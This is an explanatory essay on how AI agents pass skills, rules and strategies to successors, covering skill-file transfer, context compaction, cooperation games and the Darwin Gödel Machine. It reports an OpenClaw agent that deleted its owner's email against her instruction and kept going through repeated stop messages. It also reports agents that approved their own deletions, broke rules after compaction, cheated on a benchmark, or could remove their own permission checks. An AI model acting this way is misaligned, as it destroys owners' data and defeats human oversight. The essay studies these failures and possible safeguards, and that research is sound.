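| Model | No skill | Files made for GPT-5.5 | Files revised for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
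| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

Opus and Kimi provide the clearest comparison because both completed 16 tasks, or 28 percent, without a skill, and both ran in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. With identical skill files, Opus rose to 58 percent and Kimi only to 33 percent. Since the files were the same, the difference must come from how the models interpreted them and carried them out.

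The last column may overstate the value of tailoring a file to its reader. With the files in that column, a model could retry a task after each revision, and its best result counted. It had no such revisions with the files made for GPT-5.5, so some of the difference could come from the extra attempts.

These studies don't test prose alone. The prompts in *SKILLREVISE* specify a single Markdown document with a purpose, a procedure and a list of constraints, and no separate scripts. But the document can quote commands, and much of the advice concerns programs the agent should write or run. In the Apple robot experiments, weaker models also benefited less from a stronger model's folder, and those folders contained both notes and code.

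Ma and colleagues tested more transfers, using six models and four benchmarks. They created a skill from each model's attempts and gave it to the other five, for a total of 120 combinations. The skill left performance unchanged or improved it in 70 percent of them, and improved it by more than five points in 42 percent. In the remaining 30 percent, the receiving model did worse than it had with no skill.

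The 70 percent figure is generous because it includes skills that had already failed the original test. The researchers replaced those skills with an empty file that couldn't change anything. The method can also add scripts and reference documents to a skill, so these results don't isolate the effect of prose either. On chemistry tasks, removing the scripts and documents made the skills less effective.

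So when a lineage changes models, a file's past success is an uncertain guide to whether it should be kept. A file may survive many generations because it suits one model, then do harm in the first generation that runs on another. Retesting inherited files after a model change would catch some of these cases.

On household tasks in ALFWorld, the skills that transferred best on average came from Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the smaller models in the study. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote all the skill files, so each source model contributed only its record of successes and failures. A weaker model may have left a more useful record because it made more of the mistakes that a successor needs to know about.

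## An email agent whose summary lost its owner's instruction

A successor may need to inherit the limits its owner set, such as a request to ask before deleting anything, as well as skills. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that her agent had lost such a limit and started deleting her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat message. According to the *Compaction* page of OpenClaw's documentation, the software compacts a session, shortening it with a summary, when the session nears the maximum length the model can read. The agent that continues from the summary is in effect a successor to the earlier one.

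### What happened to the inbox

OpenClaw was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that during the compaction the agent "lost my original instruction".

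Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. According to Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," and added that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent also saved a rule to its memory requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting.

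The published accounts quote Yue's messages but not the summary, so her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The agent's "Yes, I remember" seems to contradict it, but that is weak evidence because her question had already mentioned an instruction. Yue had also deleted all the "be proactive" lines she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. It is also unclear how many emails the agent deleted. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) says it deleted the entire inbox, while *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) lists only a reported attempt to delete emails.

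### The same request in a hundred test sessions

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment modelled on this incident. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B an inbox of 460 emails, tools for listing, reading and deleting them, and a request for suggestions that ended with "don't act until I tell you to". When a session exceeded 100,000 tokens, the model summarized it and continued from the summary. Scripted messages such as "Keep going" urged the agent on, but none approved a deletion. The researchers generated 20 summaries and ran the agent from each one five times, for 100 sessions.

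The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, nearly always when the summary had dropped the instruction:

| Instruction in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 25 | 2 |
| Lost | 75 | 28 |

The 25 sessions in the first row come from only five summaries, so the sample is small. In most sessions without the instruction, the agent still deleted nothing, perhaps because many summaries described the job as making suggestions. In one session that did end in deletions, compaction had removed the owner's instruction and also changed the agent's goal to deleting promotional and spam emails.

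Wang and colleagues also had the agent continue from the same summaries but repeated the instruction in the first new message. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, it wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. A summary that preserved the instruction perfectly would therefore have prevented only some of the deletions.

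### Why limits disappear before goals

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long records of chats, tool use and research. Their compaction methods kept 17 percent of the instructions on average. On one set of records, the best methods kept about 90 percent when the history had 10,000 tokens, but far fewer at 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length as histories grew, which left less room for each instruction. This may be one reason why a test on a small inbox is a poor guide to how an agent will handle a large one.

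Most of these methods used small models or no language model at all. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined stronger models and 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions. The next summary kept 81 percent of the instructions. Summaries dropped 6.2 percent of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9 percent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what not to do or touch.

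Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue if the summary leaves out a prohibition, though perhaps not in the way the user wanted. An agent can also work out much of its goal from the half-finished program on its disk, but a prohibition that the user typed into the chat may exist nowhere else.

They also tracked three rules against cheating in a benchmark where agents rebuild existing programs. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summarizing prompt included an explicit request for constraints. Losses accumulate over repeated summaries, as they do in other repeated rewrites, but part of the rise may reflect the mix of models, because the models that compacted most often probably contributed most of the later summaries. Claude Opus 4.6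 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the missing rules don't explain it.

Context collapse made an agent worse at its task, but losing a prohibition may not affect its score. Two of the models scored about the same whether they compacted often or rarely. Selecting for high scores would therefore do little to preserve the rules, and might even work against a rule like Yue's, since an agent that doesn't wait for approval finishes sooner.

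An agent's score can fall when it loses the reasons behind its earlier decisions. In one variant, Salle and colleagues removed the agent's earlier reasoning before the model wrote the summary. GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while two other models were unaffected. Perhaps those two could reconstruct the reasons from the files, or didn't need them.

### The same rule in different places

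The inbox experiment had no sessions that ran past 100,000 tokens without a summary, so session length rather than summarization could explain some of the deletions. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests the effect of compaction more directly by giving agents the same forbidden request with and without it. In one task, a company rule prohibits email to outside addresses, and after some routine work a user asks the agent to email someone outside the company.

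When they could see the full history, none of seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30 percent of cases on average. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Three other models judged whether each of 81 summaries still contained the rule. Agents broke it in 40 percent of the cases where it was missing and in none of the 18 where it was present.

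Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models' training often leads them to refuse requests that would break these general rules, so a successor with the same weights inherits that limit without needing a file. Yue's wish to approve deletions was more like a company rule, since deleting old email is normally reasonable.

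Chen also tested the same rules in different places. Rules in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software carries forward unchanged, were as effective after compaction as before. When the rule was a user's instruction, violations rose by 50 points after compaction, and when it was an entry from the agent's memory, they rose by 45. Storing a rule in memory doesn't protect it if the software loads it into the conversation and then summarizes it with everything else.

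In another test, one model wrote the summary and another continued from it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of cases with its own summaries and in 53 percent with DeepSeek's. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek itself broke the rules in 93 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33 percent. The model writing the summary and the model acting on it therefore both seem to affect the violation rate, although Chen concludes that only the writer does.

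### Three forms of "do not delete without approval"

An owner could write this limit as a sentence that ends up in a summary, write it in a file that the software never summarizes, or build it into the software as a permission check.

| Form | What can be lost | Must the successor understand and accept it? | In an unforeseen case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in a summary | All or part of the rule, at any compaction | Yes | The successor interprets whatever wording is left |
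| Sentence in a protected file | Nothing through compaction, but someone may edit the file or the software may not load it | Yes | The successor interprets the full wording and any reason given |
| Permission check | Nothing through compaction, but someone may change or remove the code | No | The software applies the condition as written, whether or not it makes sense |

Keeping instructions out of the text to be summarized is already common. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for compaction, carries the system prompt and task instruction forward word for word and summarizes only what follows. OpenClaw keeps standing instructions in files called AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide by one of the software's maintainers, advises users to put lasting rules there because instructions typed in conversation don't survive compaction. The software still has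 to show the file to the model. OpenClaw's *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* lets users choose which sections of AGENTS.md the agent receives again after compaction. A rule in any other section could remain in the file but have no effect.

People often give instructions in chat without thinking about files. Wang and colleagues therefore had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the software attached to the summary. The list kept over 90 percent of the instructions. On questions with two possible actions, accuracy rose from about 54 percent, little better than guessing, to between 93 and 96 percent.

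The method removes duplicates, but it has no step for deleting an instruction the owner has withdrawn. Yue's instruction was supposed to lapse once she approved the suggestions. A successor that kept receiving the original sentence would have to infer from other text that the instruction no longer applied.

A permission check doesn't depend on the model's reading of anything. In simplified form:

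```python
def delete_email(email_id):
    if not owner_approved(email_id):
        raise PermissionError("Ask the owner first.")
    move_to_trash(email_id)
```

If `owner_approved` consults a record that only the owner can change, this function would still block the deletion of an unapproved email even if a successor lost every note about deletion, or read the rule and disagreed with it. The deletion tool in the inbox experiment had no such check, so the owner had to rely on the model's compliance, and as VelvetShark points out, prompts don't enforce rules.

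But the function doesn't include the reason for the rule. Suppose an owner wants to approve deletions because a court may ask for old emails. Suppose also that the mail service erases archived messages after a year. The check doesn't stop the agent from archiving emails, because its author thought only of deletion. It also blocks the agent from removing an exact duplicate, though the owner wouldn't mind the removal. A comment could explain the reason, but only to a model that read the code.

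A note that gives the reason covers both cases if the successor reasons well. The successor would ask before archiving an old contract and could see that a duplicate doesn't matter. But it could also decide that no court would want a particular newsletter and delete it without asking. The owner can combine the two forms by using a check for actions that must never happen without approval and a note that explains why.

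OpenClaw's emergency stop had a similar weakness to the deletion check. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that the software had a coded response to a plain "stop", but she had worded her messages differently. Version 2026.2.24, dated the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" to the recognized phrases and allowed punctuation after them (OpenClaw, *Changelog*, 2026), though the entry doesn't mention the incident. A person would have understood her messages, but software that matches fixed phrases recognizes only the wording its programmers anticipated. Once they add a phrase, it works regardless of how the model interprets the conversation.

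### When the agent can edit the check

One reply is that a permission check is only a file, so an agent that can edit its own code, as some self-improving agents can, could change or remove the check and pass the new version to its successors. It might do so without intending harm, for example by mistaking the refusal for a bug while trying to make its tools fail less often. Protected prose has the same problem, since OpenClaw itself wrote the new approval rule into MEMORY.md and could presumably rewrite it later.

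The owner can avoid this by running the check somewhere the agent has no permission to write, such as on the mail server. The limit then no longer passes through either channel, and successors are subject to it because they use the same mail account. This works well for an agent with an owner, but a lineage that copied itself without human control might have nobody to maintain such a check. A check in the lineage's own code would last only if each generation left it in place. That would depend partly on whether they understood and accepted its purpose, which the function doesn't contain.

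## The Donor Game: selection among strategies inherited as text

In the telephone game and DELEGATE-52, every text went on to the next reader regardless of how the previous reader had behaved, so there was no selection. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) added selection in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Their agents inherited written strategies for a game about generosity, and only the agents that finished richest passed their strategies on.

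### How the game works

Twelve agents, all running on the same model, each start with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the software pairs them up, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor decides how much to give, and the recipient receives twice that amount. In the next round they swap roles and meet new partners. If donors always gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units. But any single donor does better in the short run by keeping what it has.

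No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never give anything back to its donor. Generosity benefits the donor only if other agents see it and reward it, a mechanism called indirect reciprocity. The donor therefore sees what share of its resources the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner gave in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

Each generation plays twice, and the software averages the scores, because recipients in the last round have an advantage. The six richest agents survive, and six newcomers replace the rest. Each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and final scores, along with the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." It reasons briefly and writes its strategy in one sentence, which the software shows it before every donation. A run lasts ten generations.

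A strategy can therefore change when the newcomer rewrites what it inherits, which affects copy fidelity, and again in every round when the newcomer interprets its own sentence, which affects expression fidelity.

### What happened with three models

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models from 2024. They also ran a version in which donors could punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. The third column of the table shows only each model's best run.

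| Model | Average wealth over ten generations | Change in donations per generation | Encounters with punishment, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose | +4.35% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Changed little | +1.23% | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly | −1.65% | 1.65% |

The option to punish made Claude's agents somewhat richer and Gemini's much poorer, because Gemini's agents used it far too often. It made little difference to GPT-4o's agents. Claude's agents almost never punished anyone, so if the option really helped them, it must have done so through the threat of punishment. The gain could also be luck, since there were five runs and their results varied widely.

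Results varied a good deal between runs of the same model. Claude's agents became cooperative in only three of the five runs without punishment. In those three, the first generation gave on average 50, 53 and 54 percent of its resources; in the other two, it gave 44 and 47 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum of initial generosity to avoid ending in mutual stinginess. This fits the five runs, but the differences are small and they proposed the explanation after seeing the results.

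The strategies grew longer and more complicated, especially Claude's. One from the first generation starts by giving 40 percent, then matches the average of the three donations it can see, staying between 10 and 70 percent. One from the tenth generation starts at 62 percent and weights those donations "76% on A's donation, 19% on B's, 5% on C's". It also gives less to anyone who recently gave under 24 percent, and adds a bonus in "the final 14% of rounds". The bonus never takes effect because the agents don't know how many rounds there are. Selection can't remove an instruction like this, since it doesn't affect anyone's score. GPT-4o's strategies became less generous, with an opening donation of 20 percent in one first-generation example and 6 percent in one from the tenth.

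Later researchers have questioned how widely these results apply. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) points out that a central system gives every agent accurate information about the others, and that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game of fixed length. A purely selfish agent has no reason to donate in the last round, so it has none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Vallinder and Hughes prevented this reasoning by hiding the game's length, but real agents would still need a source of accurate information about one another. Newer models may also play differently. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* found that, in six other games, models with explicit reasoning cooperated less and enforced norms less than models without it.

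### Separating selection from rewriting

Claude's agents became more generous, but selection may not be the reason. Vallinder and Hughes offer three explanations. Claude's first generation was already more generous. Its strategies may also have been better at withholding donations from stingy agents, allowing generous agents to survive. In the best Claude run, selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Finally, the rewriting may have been biased towards generosity. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. If this bias were the whole explanation, Claude's agents would have become more generous even if the survivors had been chosen at random.

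The Price equation separates these effects into a selection term, Cov(w, Z), and a transmission term, E_w(ΔZ), where Z is the share an agent gives. The selection term is positive when generous agents leave more successors, and the transmission term is positive when successors give more on average than their parents did. The equation is true of any population because its forms are "simply notational descriptions for change" (*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, 2025). It can't predict whether agents will become generous, but it identifies two quantities to measure. Measuring them is awkward in the Donor Game because every newcomer reads six strategies, and the experimenter has to decide how much of its behaviour to credit to each parent.

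Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with a simpler design and a control that the Donor Game lacked. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved multiplication problems for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the model wrote a prompt for its replacement by rewriting that of one of the five most profitable agents, with the instruction to vary it. Wrong answers cost money in one market, and each token of output cost money in another. In the control, the software removed two agents at random each round and also chose the prompts to rewrite at random. Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts had access to the payment rule, so improvements could not be planned.

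| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 (%) | Accuracy in round 25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37 | 94 |
| Tokens cost money | 37 | 10 |
| No selection | 38 | 67 |

Accuracy in the control rose by 29 points without any selection, apparently because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, this rise wasn't statistically significant, but both markets differed significantly from the control. Someone who saw only the first market would have credited selection with its entire 57-point gain. The control may exaggerate the effect of the model's rewriting tendency in that market, because the control replaced two agents per round and the market replaced only 0.74 on average, so the market's prompts were rewritten fewer times.

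In the token market, selection overcame the upward bias. Late prompts contain lines such as "Silence is mandatory", and agents that don't write out their working use few tokens but get the answer wrong. Accuracy fell, although the market had no penalty for it, because it depends on written reasoning, which uses tokens. Selection for one trait can therefore change another that nobody meant to select.

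### How an attractor limits selection

A bias in rewriting can stop selection from making progress even while selection stays strong. Take an invented population of agents that give an average of 0.3 of their resources. Each generation, selection raises the average by S = 0.1. Rewriting then moves every strategy a fraction a of the way toward an attractor at m = 0.3, like the attractors in the telephone game:

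new average = (1 − a)(old average + S) + a × m

With a = 0.5, selection raises the average from 0.3 to 0.4, and rewriting brings it back to 0.35. The next generation reaches 0.375 and the one after that 0.3875. Progress ends when the new average equals the old one, which happens at

m + S(1 − a)/a

For a = 0.5 this is 0.4. In each generation, selection then raises the average from 0.4 to 0.5 and rewriting lowers it back to 0.4, so the two terms in the Price equation are +0.1 and −0.1. The most generous agents still win, but the average stays at 0.4.

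For a = 0.1 the formula gives 1.2, but an agent can give at most 1. Selection can therefore push the parents to that maximum, and rewriting brings their successors back only to 0.93. Starting from 0.3, the average passes 0.9 in the eleventh generation. Even weak selection can have a large effect when the pull is small. If the pull removes 60 percent of the distance to the attractor over 50 generations, a is about 0.018, and selection of only 0.01 per generation would hold the average about 0.54 above the attractor.

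The example favors selection by keeping S constant. Selection depends on differences between agents, and moving every strategy halfway toward the same point halves those differences, so S also shrinks unless rewriting adds new variation.

A lineage can weaken the pull toward the attractor by leaving some files unchanged. If half the agents in each generation keep their strategies, as survivors in the Donor Game presumably do, and the newcomers move halfway to the attractor, the population average moves only a quarter of the way. It then settles at 0.6 instead of 0.4.

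The attractor's position, m, also matters. If a model's rewriting tended toward generous strategies, with m at 0.9, say, agents would become generous without any selection. Differences in m could largely explain the difference between Claude and GPT-4o in the Donor Game, but Vallinder and Hughes didn't measure m. They propose testing newcomers' strategies against a fixed set of other players.

### Strategies turned into programs before they compete

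An experimenter can also remove the rewriting. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies in prose, then used GPT-4o to turn each one into a Python function. Only the functions played, so no model interpreted the prose again.

The game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, so unlike in the Donor Game, players could reward or punish an opponent for how it had treated them.

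For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The researchers checked that the programs were safe to run, and repaired bugs where they could tell what the model had meant. They then formed populations of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. Before every match, each player drew a program at random from the 25 for its attitude. After all the players had played each other, the software cloned one of them, with higher scorers more likely to be picked, and the clone replaced a player chosen at random. This continued until only one attitude was left.

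Selection here acts on an attitude, which is in effect a set of 25 programs. A clone inherits exactly the same set, so the transmission term in the Price equation is zero, and the mix of attitudes changes only through selection and chance. Selection can't favour the best program within a set, a limit Willis and colleagues intended. It also can't produce a program that wasn't there at the start, and an attitude that dies out never returns. In the Donor Game, by contrast, newcomers could add a clause to a successful strategy, though the addition might make it worse.

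If the three attitudes did equally well, each would take over an evenly mixed population a third of the time. With the standard prompt, the aggressive attitude took over in 4 percent of runs with Claude's strategies and 14 percent with GPT-4o's. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, equal success would have meant aggression taking over in 67 percent of runs. It took over in 36 percent with Claude's strategies and 66 percent with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's aggressive programs scored better against aggressive opponents than its cooperative programs did, so cooperation had little advantage in a mostly aggressive population. Random mistakes also generally helped aggression, perhaps because a player can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident.

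GPT-4o's agents thus became stingier over the generations in the Donor Game, but its cooperative and neutral programs usually beat its aggressive ones in the experiments with programs. This may be partly because the programs were not rewritten, so nothing could make them stingier after the first generation. The experiments can't confirm this because they also differ in the game, whether players meet again, and the starting mix, which was one-third cooperative by design in the balanced runs.

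*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the study with four newer models. With an even starting mix of attitudes and no random mistakes, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, although its predecessor GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the Donor Game. A ranking of companies based on the 2024 results would therefore be a poor guide to current models.

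Accurate inheritance lets selection keep whichever strategies earn the most, whether cooperative or selfish. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation in which 512 simulated users could copy the model and attitude of users who earned more, then draw a ready-made program to match. The users played three games in which selfish behaviour harms the whole group. In groups of 64, selection favoured selfishness, and only 9 to 19 percent of users still had the cooperative attitude at the end, depending on the game. In groups of four, 18 to 56 percent did, probably because a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperators, who then do very well.

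### When selection works without faithful copies

The invented example suggests that selection works poorly on prose when rewriting is strong. Anthropologists had a similar argument about human culture long before language models. Dan Sperber, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer argued that people reconstruct ideas rather than copy them, and that attractors, the forms minds tend to reconstruct, therefore overwhelm selection. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted that copying may be very inaccurate, but gave three mathematical models in which selection still works, each under different conditions.

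One model has two attractors instead of one. An idea is a number between 0 and 1, and each learner's version moves halfway toward 0 if the original was below 0.6, or halfway toward 1 if it was above. People with higher values have an advantage of at most 5 percent in attracting imitators. In a simulation of 200 people, the ideas soon gathered at the two ends. Copying was then almost exact, because an idea that has reached an attractor stays there, and the weak selective advantage carried the population toward 1. A strong pull can therefore help selection, but only if it leaves more than one stable form to choose from. Strategies for the Donor Game might work this way if both "give nothing" and "match what the recipient gave" survived rewriting intact.

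Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that this model treats attraction as deterministic. They argue that if attraction only makes some changes more probable than others, both attraction and selection affect the outcome. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so their rewriting probably fits this probabilistic version better, and a strategy could sometimes jump from one attractor to the other.

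In another of Henrich and Boyd's models, learners consult several people and adopt whichever of two ideas seems more common. If learners misread each person 20 percent of the time but consult ten people, most of the mistakes cancel out. When everyone in the population holds the same idea, only about 2 percent of learners end up with the wrong one. If one idea also makes people twice as successful, and successful people attract more learners, that idea readily spreads. Newcomers in the Donor Game read six strategies, but their instructions are to modify the advice, not to adopt what most of the strategies have in common.

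The last model needs neither several attractors nor a majority. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most do worse. But the copies vary, and a lucky mistake occasionally produces someone better than the original, whom everybody copies next. The average skill changes in each step by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β measures how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. If α is three times β, skill improves with 12 or more learners. If α is five times β, it takes 84. Random variation helps because it gives selection more to choose from, whereas a consistent loss always hurts.

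When agents inherit prose, the last two models depend on successors making different mistakes. If the successors share a language model that always drops the same kind of exception, consulting the majority would repeat the omission, and no successor would restore the exception by chance.

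## The Darwin Gödel Machine: selection among agents inherited as code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, software cloned successful players exactly, so selection could only choose among the starting strategies. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) also keeps exact copies, but its agents write new versions of themselves as well. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the system at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, and describe it in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for real agents, so the DGM makes the change and tests the result.

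### One round of the loop

The first agent is a small Python program built around a language model whose weights never change. It has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. The agent's prompts are in the same repository as its code, so its successors inherit some prose along with the code.

Each round has four steps:

1. Software chooses a parent from the archive, which contains every working agent so far.
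2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Software tests the child on 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on about 50 more. The strongest agents get a longer test.

A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Selection therefore acts mainly through the choice of parents. Each agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to a weight:

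weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves 20 percent and has no children gets 0.047, so the software is almost as likely to choose it.

When o1 looks for improvements on SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, its input also includes the hidden tests for the failed task. An agent could benefit from this by storing the answers, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign that any had.

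### Gains and ablations

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50 percent of the test tasks, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search. The first agent scored about the same on those 50 tasks as on the full benchmark, so they weren't noticeably easier. Selection had probably favoured an agent that happened to do well on those particular tasks.

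Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler versions. The table shows success rates in percent, using the tasks from the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

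Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the progress. One bad edit then affected every later agent, because there was no earlier version to return to. Always choosing the best agent also did worse than the full system. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, had scored below their own parents, and a search that always chose the best agent could have missed that lineage.

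The third row tests whether the agents got better at improving agents. When the first agent made all the edits, SWE-bench success still rose by 19 points, so most of the 30-point gain didn't require a better editor. The other 11 points are evidence that self-improvement helped, though it's hard to know how much of that is luck. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the versions without an archive or a changing editor.

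### The edits that lasted and where they worked

The best agents inherited changes to both their tools and their way of working. They could view selected lines of a file and replace a particular piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account, and had a model choose the best solution. None of this is specific to one project or programming language, which may be why some of it transferred well:

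| Evolved on | Tested on | First agent (%) | Best agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |
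| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements are general. The agent evolved on SWE-bench fits that reading, since it did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved there. But the benefit also depends on the model, as it does with inherited skill files. The Polyglot agent's code helped the two Claude models little, perhaps because its edits mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. The SWE-bench agent's code gained 40.5 points with one new model and only 10 with another.

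Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent that had evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

### What exact copies give selection

A bad edit in the DGM wastes some money on testing, but it can't damage the parent, whose files stay in the archive. In the Donor Game, by contrast, a strategy was lost once the last agent using it dropped out.

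*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models programs that design their own successors, with no guarantee that the successors will be any better. Fitness can even fall towards zero. But if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that keeps reproducing itself unchanged, then in the long run fitness converges to the highest value the lineage can reach. The DGM's archive serves a similar purpose without requiring any agent to copy itself, although 80 rounds are far too few to test a long-run result.

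Because a child starts as a copy of its parent, software can also list every line that differs. The improved edit tool is a good example. In simplified form, the change might look like this:

```diff
- def edit(path, file_text):
-     write(path, file_text)
+ def edit(path, old, new):
+     text = read(path)
+     if text.count(old) != 1:
+         raise ValueError("The text must appear exactly once.")
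+     write(path, text.replace(old, new))
```

A researcher can read the lines of code an edit adds, remove them and test the agent again. If the edit is useful, descendants inherit it word for word until one of them changes it. One early SWE-bench agent, number 24 in the archive, became the ancestor of a large group of agents that built on its code.

This edit also makes inheritance more accurate. The first agent's edit tool could only overwrite a whole file, and in DELEGATE-52 models often lost or altered text when they rewrote files this way. With the new tool, the model changes only part of a file and software preserves the rest, much as ACE does with its playbook. The better tool may be one reason 51.3 percent of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the first agent made every edit. The tool protects the prompts in the repository as well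 as the programs, so the accuracy comes from changing files in small pieces, not from any special property of code.

### Passengers

Selection acts on whole agents rather than individual edits. Suppose a lineage picks up one edit that raises its score by eight points and another that lowers it by three. An agent with both still scores five points higher than one with neither, and its children inherit both. Biologists call this hitchhiking. An edit that has no effect on the score can spread in the same way, whether it is a harmless unused tool or a fault that appears only outside the tests.

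Researchers could look for passengers by removing the edits one at a time, but checking a lineage of ten edits would cost about $3,500, since testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. The results also wouldn't be very informative, because for an agent that solves half its tasks, the standard error on 60 tasks is about 6.5 percentage points, more than twice the harm in this example.

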